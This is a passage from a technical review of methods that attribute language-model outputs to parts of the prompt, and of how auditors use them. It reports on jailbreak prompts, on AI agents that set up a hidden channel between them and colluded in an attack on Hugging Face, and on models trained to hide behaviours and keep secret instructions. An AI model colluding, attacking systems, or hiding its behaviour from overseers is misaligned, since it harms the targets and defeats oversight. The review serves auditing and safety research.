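FeatureSHAP may not even have been able to fail this test. According to the experimental settings, it used only prompts with a single feature deleted. Deleting the inserted sentence restores the original prompt, and the filter has already ensured that the output is the same with or without that sentence. The similarity is therefore exactly 1, the maximum, so the sentence automatically gets the lowest possible score. Elsewhere, however, Vitale and colleagues refer to exact Shapley values, which require every coalition of features. If they used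 those, the low scores are stronger evidence for the method, because a nonsensical sentence could easily have affected the output when most of the other requirements were missing.

The comparison with TokenSHAP is uneven in either case, because TokenSHAP scored each token of the inserted sentence separately and Vitale and colleagues added the scores together. Their filter guarantees that deleting the whole sentence changes nothing, but deleting a single word might still change something, and a dozen small scores can add up.

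They also surveyed 37 people, nearly half of them doctoral students, who gave FeatureSHAP's explanations a median rating of 4 out of 5 for faithfulness. The participants saw the prompt, the output and the highlighted features, but not how the model behaved when a feature was missing, so their ratings show only that FeatureSHAP's scores match what programmers expect.

### Finding the gender word

ConceptX, which scores only words with substantial meaning, has done well when a cause was planted in the prompt. It finds these words with a grammar parser and checks how many links each has in ConceptNet, a database of relations between everyday concepts. It then runs the model on sampled combinations of the words and scores each one much as TokenSHAP does, by comparing how close in meaning the replies are to a target when the word is included and when it is left out. Its scores, like TokenSHAP's,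 are therefore closer to Banzhaf values than to Shapley values. The target can be the original reply, a reference text or a single word.

*Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* reports a test on 240 prompts such as "You are a woman. Describe an ideal CEO." Each prompt tells the model that it is a man or a woman and gives it a neutral instruction, and the attribution method should identify the gender word. On each of Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o mini, the ConceptX methods ranked the gender word first or second in over 50 per cent of cases, while TokenSHAP did so in under 10 per cent.

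Much of this difference comes from the number of words each method has to rank. The CEO prompt has at most four content words ("woman", "describe", "ideal" and "CEO"), so a random order would put "woman" in the top two half the time. In a longer prompt asking for advice on using public transport safely, which has six or seven content words, a random order would do so about 30 per cent of the time. Compared with these chance levels, "over 50 per cent" is a modest result.

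TokenSHAP ranks all eight words of the first prompt, so it would score 25 per cent by chance, or 20 per cent if the two full stops count as tokens. Its result of under 10 per cent is worse than chance, which suggests that it consistently ranks the gender word low. That ranking may be correct, because TokenSHAP measures how much of the original reply's wording survives, and deleting "CEO" probably changes the wording far more than deleting "woman". A reply's topic and its sexism can have different causes, and TokenSHAP's value function mostly reflects the topic.

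One version of ConceptX has a second advantage because its target is the word "woman" or "man". It ranks the gender word first nearly twice as often as the version whose target is the original reply. This is expected because a model given "person" instead of "woman" will write "she" less often, which makes its reply less similar to the word "woman". A fair description of a female CEO would produce the same high score. An auditor who chooses this target must already suspect the gender word, and it would then be simpler to swap "woman" for "man" and compare the replies.

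The test also lacks an independent check that the replies were biased. GPT-4o mini's gender words received lower scores than the other models', and *Concept-Level Explainability* presents this as a sign that the model is less biased. But in the test of the method, a low rank for the gender word counts as a failure. Rating the replies separately for stereotypes would show whether a low rank reflects a less biased model or a failure of the method.

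### Tracing a wrong answer through a long document

*TracLLM* reports a more convincing set of tests. Each prompt is many thousands of words long and contains a few planted passages that lead the model to a wrong answer chosen in advance. The experimenters then count how many of the planted passages the method finds.

TracLLM searches by elimination. Suppose a document has 200 passages and the user wants the five most responsible. TracLLM splits the document into eight groups of 25, scores each group as a single feature, keeps the five highest-scoring groups and splits each in half. It repeats this until every remaining group is one passage. This takes six rounds and scores at most 58 groups, so each sampled order needs at most 58 model runs instead of about 200. The prompts also get shorter as groups drop out. TracLLM runs this search with three scoring methods (Shapley values, the effect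 of removing each group, and the effect of each group alone) and takes each passage's highest score.

The table compares it with simpler methods on Llama 3.1 8B. The long documents average about 11,000 words and contain five copies of the planted text. Each search prompt has 50 texts retrieved from a collection with five false texts planted in it. Precision is the share of identified passages that were planted.

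| Method | Documents, precision | Documents, seconds | Search, precision | Search, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal effect | 0.17 | 192 | 0.24 | 33 |
| Each passage alone | 0.94 | 4 | 0.87 | 2 |
| Shapley, 5 orders (search: 10) | 0.68 | 456 | 0.82 | 152 |
| Shapley, 20 orders | 0.95 | 1,876 | 0.89 | 304 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 404 | 0.89 | 144 |

With enough orders, Shapley values find nearly all the planted passages they could be expected to find. TracLLM does as well in a fifth to a half of the time, and its speed advantage grows with the length of the prompt. For a 40,000-word document, the Shapley calculation took 18 times as long as TracLLM. Removal effects do badly, as they did in the medical prompt with five copies of a false claim.

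But the method in the second row is as good as TracLLM on the documents and takes a hundredth of the time. It gives the model one passage at a time and measures how likely the wrong answer is. This works because any one of the planted passages is enough to produce the wrong answer. It works less well when there is only one planted passage. In prompts of the first kind, it then found the planted passage 84 per cent of the time, against 93 per cent for TracLLM. It fails when the wrong answer needs two passages together. When this was tested on GPT-4o mini, it found 14 per cent of the planted passages in long documents and 36 per cent in search results, against 95 and 91 per cent for TracLLM.

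The comparison leaves out removal effects, which should do well in this case because deleting either of the two necessary passages stops the wrong answer. An auditor could therefore start with two quick tests, running each passage alone and then deleting each passage in turn. These tests would miss some causes, which are the best reason to spend the extra computation on Shapley values. Suppose the answer depends on two statements and each appears twice in the document. No passage produces the answer alone, and deleting any single passage changes nothing, but each of the four passages has a Shapley value of 1/4.

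TracLLM's most accurate scores average only the largest fifth of each passage's marginal contributions, so they are not quite Shapley values either. It leaves out the rest because a passage that completes a chain of reasoning adds nothing until the rest of the chain is present. In one setting, this raised precision from 0.78 to 0.90. It would also detect the prompt line that asked for dry humour, whose positive and negative effects cancel in an ordinary average. The scores no longer add up to the total, so they are useful for identifying likely causes but not for dividing credit among them.

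Deleting the passages that TracLLM identified confirms that it had found the cause. With three planted passages, the chosen wrong answer appeared in 77 per cent of the long-document cases before the deletion and 3 per cent after. For the search results, the rate fell from 50 to 7 per cent, close to the 5 per cent rate without planted text.

It is less clear how far this extends to natural causes, because planted passages tend to state the answer they produce. Simply comparing the meaning of each passage with that of the output, without altering any prompts, had a precision of 0.72 on the same long documents. *TracLLM* also mentions a natural case, a joke on Reddit that led Google's search summaries to recommend glue for keeping cheese on a pizza, but that comment states the answer too. These tests provide little evidence about causes like the instruction to play a sharp-tongued comedian,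 which contains nothing of the eventual insult.

### Token noise

*Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (Mohammadi, 2024) reports a more troubling result from experiments on simulated customers. Token noise is Mohammadi's term for a model's dependence on parts of a prompt that don't change the choice on offer. The paper's current version tests four recent models with public weights: Qwen 3.8 27B, Meta's Muse Glimmer, and Google's Gemma 4 in two sizes. In the main example, the model must choose between Flight A ($200, 5 hours) and Flight B ($350, 2 hours) by answering with a single letter.

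Part of the finding, that the models are sensitive to uninformative text, can be shown without Shapley values. Adding four invisible characters after the question raised Muse Glimmer's probability of choosing Flight A from 0.438 to 0.531. Adding five blank lines lowered the smaller Gemma model's probability from 0.915 to 0.593. Mohammadi read the probabilities directly from the models, so random replies can't explain the changes. He chose these two cases because they are striking, but for three of the four models, extra blank lines changed the strength of the preference on all sixteen versions of the flight question.

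Mohammadi also divided the flight question into 49 words, values and line breaks, replaced absent words with underscores and estimated Shapley values from 1,000 orderings of these features. For Muse Glimmer, the two prices and two travel times together received 11.2 per cent of the credit when signs are ignored. The feature with the largest share was the "B." at the end of the instruction to answer "A or B." The table gives the scores in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of A divided by the probability of B, so a positive number favours Flight A. The middle column shows the effect of adding each feature to a prompt in which all the others are absent.

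| Feature | Shapley value | Effect alone | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| "$200" (Flight A) | 0.19 | 0.25 | 1.88 |
| "5 hours" (Flight A) | −0.20 | 0.25 | −1.94 |
| "$350" (Flight B) | −0.03 | −0.25 | 1.50 |
| "2 hours" (Flight B) | −0.37 | 0.06 | −2.31 |
| "B." in the instruction | −1.30 | −4.94 | −2.00 |

Judging by the removal effects, the model reads the question sensibly. Flight A's low price and Flight B's high price both favour A, the travel times favour B, and each matters about as much as the "B." does. The Shapley values for the prices and times are much smaller, which makes them look almost unimportant, and the value for "$350" has the opposite sign to its removal effect. Shapley values average over many prompts that are mostly underscores, where a lone price means nothing and a lone "B." acts almost like an instruction to answer B.

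The low share is therefore due in large part to the method. It also partly reflects the number of features, since four out of 49 would get 8.2 per cent if all received equal amounts. For Qwen, Mohammadi tried other replacements for absent words and other scales for the output, and the median share stayed between 16 and 25 per cent. Grouping the words changed the share much more, from 19 per cent with every word separate to 41 per cent with the words grouped into ten phrases, and 65 per cent with the four values separate and all the other words pooled. All four models also chose the better flight, with a probability above 0.9, whenever one flight was better on one attribute and no worse on the other.

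Mohammadi says that credit for the instruction is not an error, because the question needs an instruction. The removal effects contradict the idea that the model mostly ignores the flights, but a reader could still easily get that impression from the figure of 11.2 per cent.

His other design avoids the underscores. Its features are ten harmless edits, such as replacing "costs" with "is priced at", and a $150 change in Flight A's price, so every coalition is a complete question that a researcher could have written. There are only 2,048 coalitions, so he could calculate exact Shapley values. For Qwen and Muse Glimmer, the ten edits together received more credit than the price change on half of the sixteen flight questions. For the two Gemma models, the price change received more credit on three-quarters of the questions. This is better evidence of real sensitivity, although the edits' total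 adds up the sizes of ten scores, some with opposite signs. In Muse Glimmer's answer to the original question, the edits' scores have a total size of 1.16 but a net effect of 0.50. The price change moves that answer by 3.25 before the edits and 2.50 after them.

The experiments also contain two planted causes, and the Shapley values do badly on both. Writing "only $200" raised Muse Glimmer's probability of choosing the cheaper flight in 347 of 1,024 wordings of the question, lowered it in 429 and left it unchanged in 248. Its Shapley value was 0.03, which does not show that the word mattered in three-quarters of the wordings.

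The other planted cause was the sentence "You are a consumer." Placed before the flight question, it lowered the smaller Gemma model's probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 0.915 to 0.562. The sentence received 1 per cent of the credit, while an equal split among the 50 features would have given it 2 per cent. An auditor working down the list of scores would probably never have reached it, but running the question with and without the sentence reveals the effect.

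## Tests that remove the credited text

In a real incident, an auditor doesn't know the cause in advance, but can still test an attribution by deleting or replacing the top-ranked text and running the model again. If the harmful output stops, that text was necessary for it, given the rest of the prompt. The test requires only the prompt, access to the model and a way to recognise the harm.

Deleting text can also prevent a harmful response simply by making the prompt unclear. If an auditor takes a request for dangerous instructions and deletes the noun that names the dangerous thing, the model may respond with a request for clarification or answer a harmless question instead. Either reply is safe, but the auditor still doesn't know why the model complied with the original request. Experimenters therefore also delete a random word, to see how much of the improvement comes from damaging the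 prompt. The test can also reject a correct attribution. When either of two passages is enough to cause the harmful response, deleting the top-ranked one doesn't prevent it, because the other remains.

### One word removed from a harmful request

*Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* reports such a test on Mistral-7B. It used 1,113 prompts from Salad-Bench, a public collection of harmful requests, in versions designed to get past a model's safety training. The experimenters deleted only the top-scoring word of each prompt, or replaced it with an antonym, and Mistral answered the edited prompt. A second model, MD-Judge, labelled each reply safe or unsafe. The attack success rate (the share of prompts with an unsafe reply) was 0.463 for the unedited prompts.

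| How the word was chosen | Rate after deletion | Rate after antonym |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.383 | 0.348 |
| TokenSHAP | 0.312 | 0.343 |
| ConceptX, absent words deleted | 0.242 | 0.308 |
| ConceptX, neutral substitutes | 0.281 | 0.309 |
| ConceptX, neutral substitutes, target "harmful" | 0.315 | 0.317 |
| GPT-4o mini, asked to name the word | 0.233 | 0.278 |

The best version of ConceptX, which scores only words with substantial meaning, cut the rate by 0.221. Deleting a random word cut it by 0.080, over a third as much. When words were replaced with antonyms instead, a random choice achieved nearly three-quarters of ConceptX's reduction, and TokenSHAP was barely better than chance. Many nouns have no antonym, so the experimenters replaced those with a random word. *Concept-Level Explainability* says deletion worked better because it disrupts the sentence's structure and meaning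 more. The deletion results therefore call for caution, because disrupting a request can make it harmless whichever word made it harmful.

ConceptX also has an advantage over the random baseline, which can pick any token, including "the" or "of", and deleting those will rarely make a request harmless. Suppose, as a guess, that half the random picks were words like these and that deleting them had no effect. The other half then produced the whole reduction of 0.080, so picking content words at random would have cut the rate by 0.160, to 0.303. That would be better than TokenSHAP, and ConceptX's scores would account for only the last 0.061 of its improvement. The comparison doesn't include a baseline that deletes a random content word, though one would have been easy to add.

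ConceptX did worse when its target was the word "harmful". This version measures how close in meaning each reply is to that word, and its rate after deletion was 0.315. About half of the gap between this version and the best one comes from how they fill in absent words. With the same neutral substitutes but the original reply as the target, the rate was 0.281. The rest of the gap may arise because similarity to "harmful" is a poor measure of harm. Dangerous instructions in a friendly tone needn't resemble the word, while a refusal that mentions harmful content does, so ConceptX could credit words that provoke refusals.

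Deleting a word chosen by GPT-4o mini worked about as well as deleting one chosen by ConceptX. Adding a reminder to answer responsibly, without deleting any word, worked slightly better than either, with an attack success rate of 0.223. With this many prompts, the differences between 0.242, 0.233 and 0.223 could easily be due to chance. The reminder doesn't identify any cause, so a low attack success rate doesn't prove that a method has found one.

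The comparison omits the most obvious competitor, which is to delete each word in turn, have MD-Judge rate each new reply, and choose the word whose deletion gives the safest one. If the model always gives the same reply to the same prompt, no other way of choosing one word to delete can do better on this test. A 40-word prompt would need 40 replies. A method scores well on the test by finding words whose removal has a large effect, and an auditor can measure that effect without calculating anything like a Shapley value.

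### Sentiment in film reviews

In a test from the same paper, Gemma 3 4B and Mistral 7B classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The experimenters then deleted the word that each method ranked as most responsible for the classification. To show how far this shifted the sentence's sentiment, the table gives the average change in the probability assigned by a separate classifier.

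| How the word was chosen | Gemma 3 4B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.132 | 0.133 |
| TokenSHAP | 0.333 | 0.236 |
| Best version of ConceptX | 0.297 | 0.253 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.417 | 0.417 |

GPT-4o mini again did best, and its figure is the same for both models, which is a reason to doubt the test. The separate classifier judged the edited sentences, not Gemma or Mistral, so a method scores well by finding the word that matters to that classifier, whether or not Gemma or Mistral relied on it. A good reader could do this without access to either model, by picking out the most emotional word in a review.

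TokenSHAP did better than ConceptX on Gemma. *Concept-Level Explainability* attributes this to Gemma's reliance on words such as "not", "no" and "without", which ConceptX usually can't credit. There may be another reason. The paper counts adjectives as content words but omits them from its list of word types the software extracts. If the software follows that list, ConceptX can't credit "dull" or "brilliant" either, which would be a serious handicap with film reviews.

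### Measuring an interaction

Tests that delete one word are of little use when the remaining words imply it. Chang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *XPROMPT*, give the example of a request for a story about a doctor and his patient. Deleting either "doctor" or "patient" hardly changes the story, because the model can infer one from the other. They expect a method that deletes one word at a time to rank "his" first.

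A Shapley interaction index scores pairs of features. For a coalition S that contains neither i nor j, the joint effect of the pair beyond their separate effects is

$$\Delta_{ij}(S) = v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S)$$

and the index is a weighted average of this over all such coalitions:

$$I_{ij} = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\Delta_{ij}(S)$$

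With two features, S can only be empty. If both features are needed for a harm, the index is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. If either is enough, it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. Each feature has a Shapley value of 1/2 in both cases, but the index distinguishes them. A positive index means that the features have more effect together than the sum of their separate effects, and a negative index means that their effects overlap. For the insulting chatbot, the persona and the complaint have an index of 0.8, because their joint effect is 0.8 with or without the date.

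The index also helps with repeated text. The medical prompt contains five copies of a false claim, and the probability of bad advice rises by 0.7 whether one copy is present or all five. Two copies have a joint effect of −0.7 when the other three are absent and 0 otherwise. The index gives the first case a weight of 1/4, so its value is −0.175 for every pair of copies. Five unrelated phrases that each add 0.14 would have the same Shapley values as the copies, but an index of zero for every pair. An auditor could therefore use the index to decide which passages to group.

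Computing an index for every group of features is difficult because there are so many groups. A prompt with 100 features has 4,950 pairs and about 75 million groups of five, and each index is an average over a huge number of coalitions.

### Searching for combinations

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, avoid listing the groups. Their example is a film review that says an actor's performance "never fails to impress". Methods that score words separately give "never" and "fails" a positive score each, which hides the fact that they are positive only as a pair. SPEX treats the value function as a sum with one term for every possible group of features T:

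$$v(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq N} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, F(T)$$

The numbers F(T) are Fourier coefficients. With two features, the coefficient for the pair is a quarter of the interaction index. There are 2ⁿ coefficients, but for language models most are close to zero, and the large ones usually involve fewer than five features.

SPEX masks the input in patterns taken from error-correcting codes, which allow a receiver to recover a message from a noisy signal. A large coefficient changes sign as the masks change, and the order of the sign changes depends on which features are in its group, so a decoder can use them to identify the group. The result is a short formula that predicts the model's output for any coalition.

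Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews and two question-answering datasets. On long inputs, its formula predicted the outputs for randomly masked text up to 20 per cent better than methods that score features separately. For one question with 128 sentences of background, the top group of three was the same three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary. This is encouraging, but the annotators marked what a person needs to answer the question, which may differ from what the model used.

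Kang and colleagues' most relevant case for an auditor is a modified trolley problem. The trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever, but GPT-4o mini gave the wrong answer 92.1 per cent of the time. SHAP attributed most of the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a harmful interaction among four words, the two occurrences of "trolley" plus "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may be overfitted to the original puzzle. That is plausible, and an auditor could test it by describing the same situation with a different vehicle and a button.

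The formula's accuracy on random masks is limited evidence for auditing, because auditors mostly want to know about prompts close to the original, and with 100 features a random mask nearly always removes between 35 and 65 of them. Kang and colleagues also used the formula to choose a few features to mask in the full input. On long inputs, masking these features changed the output more than masking those chosen by single-feature methods.

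SPEX needs about 20,000 model runs for 100 features. *ProxySPEX* (2025) matches its accuracy with about a tenth as many. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues found that important groups of features tend to contain smaller important groups. When they removed one feature from a group with one of the largest coefficients, the remaining group also had one of the largest coefficients over 80 per cent of the time. ProxySPEX therefore runs the model on random masks and fits gradient-boosted trees to the results. These are small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, and they build up combinations one feature at a time. ProxySPEX then extracts the coefficients from the trees.

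Butler and colleagues compared ProxySPEX with LASSO, a regression that gives each feature a single weight and sets many of the weights to zero. ProxySPEX's predictions were about 15 to 25 per cent more accurate, and masking the features it identified changed the output over 20 per cent more. SHAP's predictions were less accurate than predicting the average output every time. This is partly because Shapley values serve a different purpose. They give heavy weight to very small and very large coalitions, which random masks almost never produce.

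Both searches work only if the harm appears in their samples. A random mask keeps five particular features together one time in 32, and ten together one time in 1,024. If a harm occurs only when ten parts of a prompt are all present, nearly every sampled reply will be harmless and give no clue to the cause. ProxySPEX could also miss a pair of features that have no average effect individually, because its trees split on one feature at a time.

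Chang and colleagues choose a number of tokens, usually three, and look for the set of that size whose removal most reduces the probability of the original reply, without trying to describe the whole value function. Their method, now called JoPA after the title of the paper's 2025 version, starts by masking the three tokens to which the reply's probability is most sensitive, judging by the model's gradients. It then repeatedly swaps a masked token for an unmasked one, favouring tokens with large gradients, and keeps each swap that lowers the reply's probability.

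This search took about 15 seconds per prompt on Llama 2, whereas deleting one token at a time with the Captum software took between 1,170 and 1,807 seconds. The gap is probably due more to the software than to the deletion method, because scoring a fixed reply takes only one model run per deleted token. JoPA also needs access to the model's internals, which outside auditors seldom have.

Chang and colleagues masked three tokens, had the model write a new reply, and measured its similarity to the original. Lower similarity means the tokens mattered more.

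| Tokens masked | Llama 2, instructions | Llama 2, news | Llama 2, counselling | Vicuna, instructions | Vicuna, news | Vicuna, counselling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.825 | 0.923 | 0.787 | 0.786 | 0.921 | 0.810 |
| Largest removal effects | 0.680 | 0.900 | 0.663 | 0.649 | 0.775 | 0.627 |
| JoPA | 0.642 | 0.841 | 0.602 | 0.639 | 0.772 | 0.620 |

The joint search helped on Llama 2, but on Vicuna it was hardly better than choosing the three tokens with the largest individual removal effects. Chang and colleagues suggest that Vicuna is worse at inferring missing words from context, which makes the words in a prompt less redundant. If so, joint searches should become more useful as models improve. JoPA always returns the number of tokens requested, even if one would have been enough. With three tokens, an auditor can test all eight combinations of keeping and removing them to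 see which ones matter.

### Simpler ways to find the cause

These searches mostly read probabilities from the model. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) introduces distribution-based sensitivity analysis, which an auditor can use with only the model's replies. The method replaces a word with others of similar meaning, samples many replies to the original and altered prompts, and compares the replies' meanings. It measures the change as an energy distance, which is twice the average difference between the two sets of replies, minus the average difference within each set. If the word has no effect, the distance should be close to zero. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a distance at least as large as the one observed.

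The method handles output randomness more carefully than most, but it measures the effects of small changes in wording. Replacing "comedian" with "comic" shows whether the exact word matters, but very little about what the persona does. The method also detects any change in meaning, whether or not it is harmful. It changes one word at a time, and Rauba and colleagues leave interactions to future work. They illustrate the method but do not test it against known causes.

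Rauba and colleagues tested a medical prompt in which none of the five top-ranked words had a statistically significant effect. They take this as confirmation that the model is stable, but it could equally mean that they drew too few replies to detect an effect. In another of their experiments, the agreement between the word rankings for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fluctuated with small samples and settled only with larger ones. An auditor who claims stability should report the largest effect that the data can't rule out.

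When an auditor already suspects a passage, it is hard to improve on the simplest method, which is to run the prompt 200 times with the passage and 200 times without it, and count the harmful replies in each set. If 90 per cent of replies are harmful with the passage and 10 per cent without it, the removal effect is 0.8, with a standard error of 0.03.

If the auditor has no suspect, the number of model runs needed depends on what the auditor can observe. The table gives approximate numbers for a prompt with 100 features, if one run is enough to find v for a coalition. The figure for ProxySPEX is the largest budget that Butler and colleagues used in their main comparison.

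| Method | Runs | Can it detect two interchangeable causes? | Does it show the effect of deleting one feature? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete each feature | 101 | No | Yes |
| Delete each feature and each pair | 5,051 | Yes | Yes |
| ProxySPEX | 5,300 | Usually | As an estimate |
| Shapley values, 100 orders | 9,900 | Yes | No |
| SPEX | 20,000 | Usually | As an estimate |

When a model's replies are random, deleting one sentence at a time loses much of its computational advantage over estimating Shapley values. With 50 sentences, taking 200 replies to the full prompt and 200 to each version with one sentence deleted requires 10,200 replies. The same number would cover 200 random orders of the sentences, with one fresh reply at every step. Since both methods need about the same number of replies, an auditor who needs a complete ranking from random replies should choose between removal effects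 and Shapley values based on the question the audit is meant to answer.

Averaging over coalitions is most useful when any one of several passages can produce the same effect and the auditor doesn't know which passages those are. In the medical prompt, the false claim's full effect appears once in every random order, when the first copy is added, however many copies there are.

An auditor can also add the passages one at a time in a single order until the harm appears, remove the passage that triggered it, and start again with the rest. With 50 passages and five copies of a claim, this takes at most about 300 runs, compared with 4,900 for 100 random orders. The result is a list of suspect passages, with no shares of credit. The procedure works best when the harm appears reliably, because one atypical reply can put the wrong passage on the list.

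## How attribution is used in real audits

Several recent investigations of language models have looked for the causes of the models' behaviour by reading transcripts, questioning the models and examining their internal workings. Shapley values are more established in finance, where supervisors mention them specifically and most models still use tabular data.

### How investigators explain a language model's behaviour

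In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were supposed to work separately on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into a program through a specified vulnerability. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR evaluates AI systems, and its team of three spent six days at OpenAI investigating.

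METR's team had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it acts), and more than 70,000 messages and files. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to search the transcripts for particular kinds of behaviour. They also traced which agents wrote and read each message, read selected passages themselves and interviewed OpenAI's researchers. METR's list of the analyses that mattered most to its results doesn't include input attribution.

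Some of METR's questions did concern causes in the input, such as whether the test itself contributed to the misconduct. METR answered that it did, because an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be exploited in the intended way, and an impossible task drives an agent to look for ways to cheat. An experimenter could check this by giving the same model solvable tasks in the same environment and counting how many agents cheat. But METR couldn't run the main model, which powered about 95 per cent of the agents involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

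The reasons that agents write down are useful evidence, but they leave some causal questions open. One agent justified continuing the attack by saying that its task was impossible and that its peers were taking part. Either reason may have been enough on its own, or the agent may have needed both. Running the agent from that point with and without each piece of information would distinguish these cases, as it did for the both-needed and either-suffices games. The cause may also lie outside the prompt. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents' training had taught them to collaborate in certain cases. Dividing credit among the agents' messages could not confirm or rule out that explanation.

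Developers have fewer such obstacles. After Grok's offensive replies, for example, xAI could test the effect of removing instructions it had given the model. xAI didn't mention Shapley values in its statement.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report released with the model in February 2026, names three other investigative tools. Activation oracles are models that describe another model's internal activity in words. Sparse autoencoders split that activity into components that are easier for people to interpret. Attribution graphs trace how such components affect each other and the output. Despite the similar name, attribution graphs are mainly used to explain what happens between the prompt and the reply, whereas Shapley attribution uses only the model's inputs and outputs.

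These approaches have their own weaknesses. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that monitoring a chain of thought misses any reasoning the model doesn't write down, and that the evaluators come largely from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. METR had a similar difficulty because GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the analysis and also powered about 5 per cent of the agents. METR found that the model often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing, and in one case failed to make clear that a disguised code submission was malicious. A removal test doesn't depend on the model's account of its reasons, although an auditor will usually still need another model to label thousands of replies.

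### Benchmarks with hidden behaviours

Researchers have also compared auditing tools on models with known faults. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and then trained them not to confess. An investigator agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

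| What the investigator could use | Successful runs, per cent |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5 |
| Chat, plus transcripts from an automated auditing tool | 30.9 |
| Chat, plus a change to the model's activity meant to make it honest | 22.3 |
| Chat, plus many passages for the model to continue, written by a helper model | 58.0 |

None of the benchmark's 13 sets of tools includes Shapley values or any other input attribution, so the results don't show how well attribution would have done. Attribution isn't an obvious choice for this task either, because the researchers trained the behaviours into the models, which makes the prompt only part of the cause. Attribution also needs an output to explain, and the investigator's main difficulty is finding a revealing one. If a model misbehaves only in certain contexts and the investigator already has a suspicious reply from it, attribution could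 help to identify the words that triggered the misbehaviour.

Even an accurate tool might not help an audit much. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced good evidence in separate tests but didn't improve the auditing agent's success rate. The agent used them too little, couldn't tell the evidence from noise, or failed to form the right hypothesis from it. A method that reliably ranks a planted passage first could have the same problems when an investigator has to work out what the passage means.

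*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a test of attribution, because one of its models has its secret in the prompt. The prompt contains an ordinary question and an instruction, such as to reply in Polish or to use only capital letters. The instruction is written in Base64, a code that turns text into a string of letters and digits. The model follows the instruction but never reveals it, and another model, too weak to decode the string, gets five guesses at what the instruction is.

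Their techniques include writing the start of the model's reply, with words such as "My secret is:", and examining its internal activity. They don't include input attribution, although it would clearly be useful here. If deleting the string changes a Polish reply into an English one, the auditor learns that the string matters and roughly what it says. A Shapley value would show only that it matters, so the auditor should keep the replies as well as the scores.

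### What financial supervisors say about SHAP

*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) reviews the rules that banks and insurers must follow when they use models. The Bank for International Settlements published the paper, but the views are the writers' own. It cites a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, in which SHAP and general measures of feature importance were the most widely used explanation methods among British financial firms.

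The International Association of Insurance Supervisors' 2025 guidance suggests that insurers could deploy complex AI systems if they also use tools such as Shapley values or LIME and recognise the tools' limitations. Where the risks are high or the tools are inadequate, it suggests considering a simpler model instead. The guidance therefore treats SHAP as an acceptable part of the evidence, but not as proof that a model is sound.

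Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list five limitations of explanation techniques in general. An explanation may not match how the model made its decision, may change drastically after a small change in the input, and may not hold for a wider population. There is no accepted way to measure whether it is correct, and a misleading explanation can look plausible. They conclude that regulators may sometimes have to accept models that perform well but are hard to explain, if firms add safeguards. For models that set a bank's capital requirements, regulators could allow them only for certain risks or set a minimum for the requirement they produce.

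CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking and financial law, also recommends that banks include SHAP and LIME tests in independent reviews and train staff in the limitations of these techniques. The BIS Innovation Hub has launched Project Noor with two supervisors, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority, to develop prototypes for explaining the models that banks use (A&O Shearman, *BIS Innovation Hub launches Project Noor to explain AI models*, 2025).

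SHAP scores are easy to misread once they leave the technical team. The insurance guidance gives an example of an explanation for customers, which says that a premium depended mainly on driving history (40 per cent impact), vehicle type (30 per cent) and location (20 per cent). Suppose the average premium is £500, this customer pays £580, and the SHAP values are as follows:

| Feature | SHAP value | Share of the total, ignoring signs |
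|---|---|---|
| Driving history | +£80 | 40% |
| Vehicle type | −£60 | 30% |
| Location | +£40 | 20% |
| Age | +£20 | 10% |

The percentages match the guidance's example, but the vehicle lowered the premium. A customer who reads "30 per cent impact" might replace the car and end up with a higher premium. Moving to an average location also might not save £40, because the premium may depend on location and driving history together.

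Experts also misread the scores, including many of the data scientists in the user studies that Kumar and colleagues reviewed. Long lists of scores are probably even harder to use. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite work suggesting that people can follow only about seven rules at once, and a prompt may have 50 sentences.

For ordinary consumers, they suggest that a counterfactual may be more suitable. For example, the bank could tell an applicant that it would have approved the mortgage if their average debt had been 15 per cent lower. Most applicants want to know what would have changed the decision, and a supervisor can check the answer by running the model again with the lower debt.

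### Limits on access

Cywiński and colleagues note that external auditors of unreleased models can generally see only inputs and outputs. Shapley attribution needs nothing else, so it should suit them, provided they can change the whole input. If the company behind the insulting chatbot lets the auditor edit only the customer's message, the persona is present in every run. The complaint then raises the chance of an insult from 0 to 0.9 and gets a Shapley value of 0.9, while the persona gets no score. The calculation is correct for the features the auditor could vary, but a reader could easily conclude that the customer alone provoked the insult.

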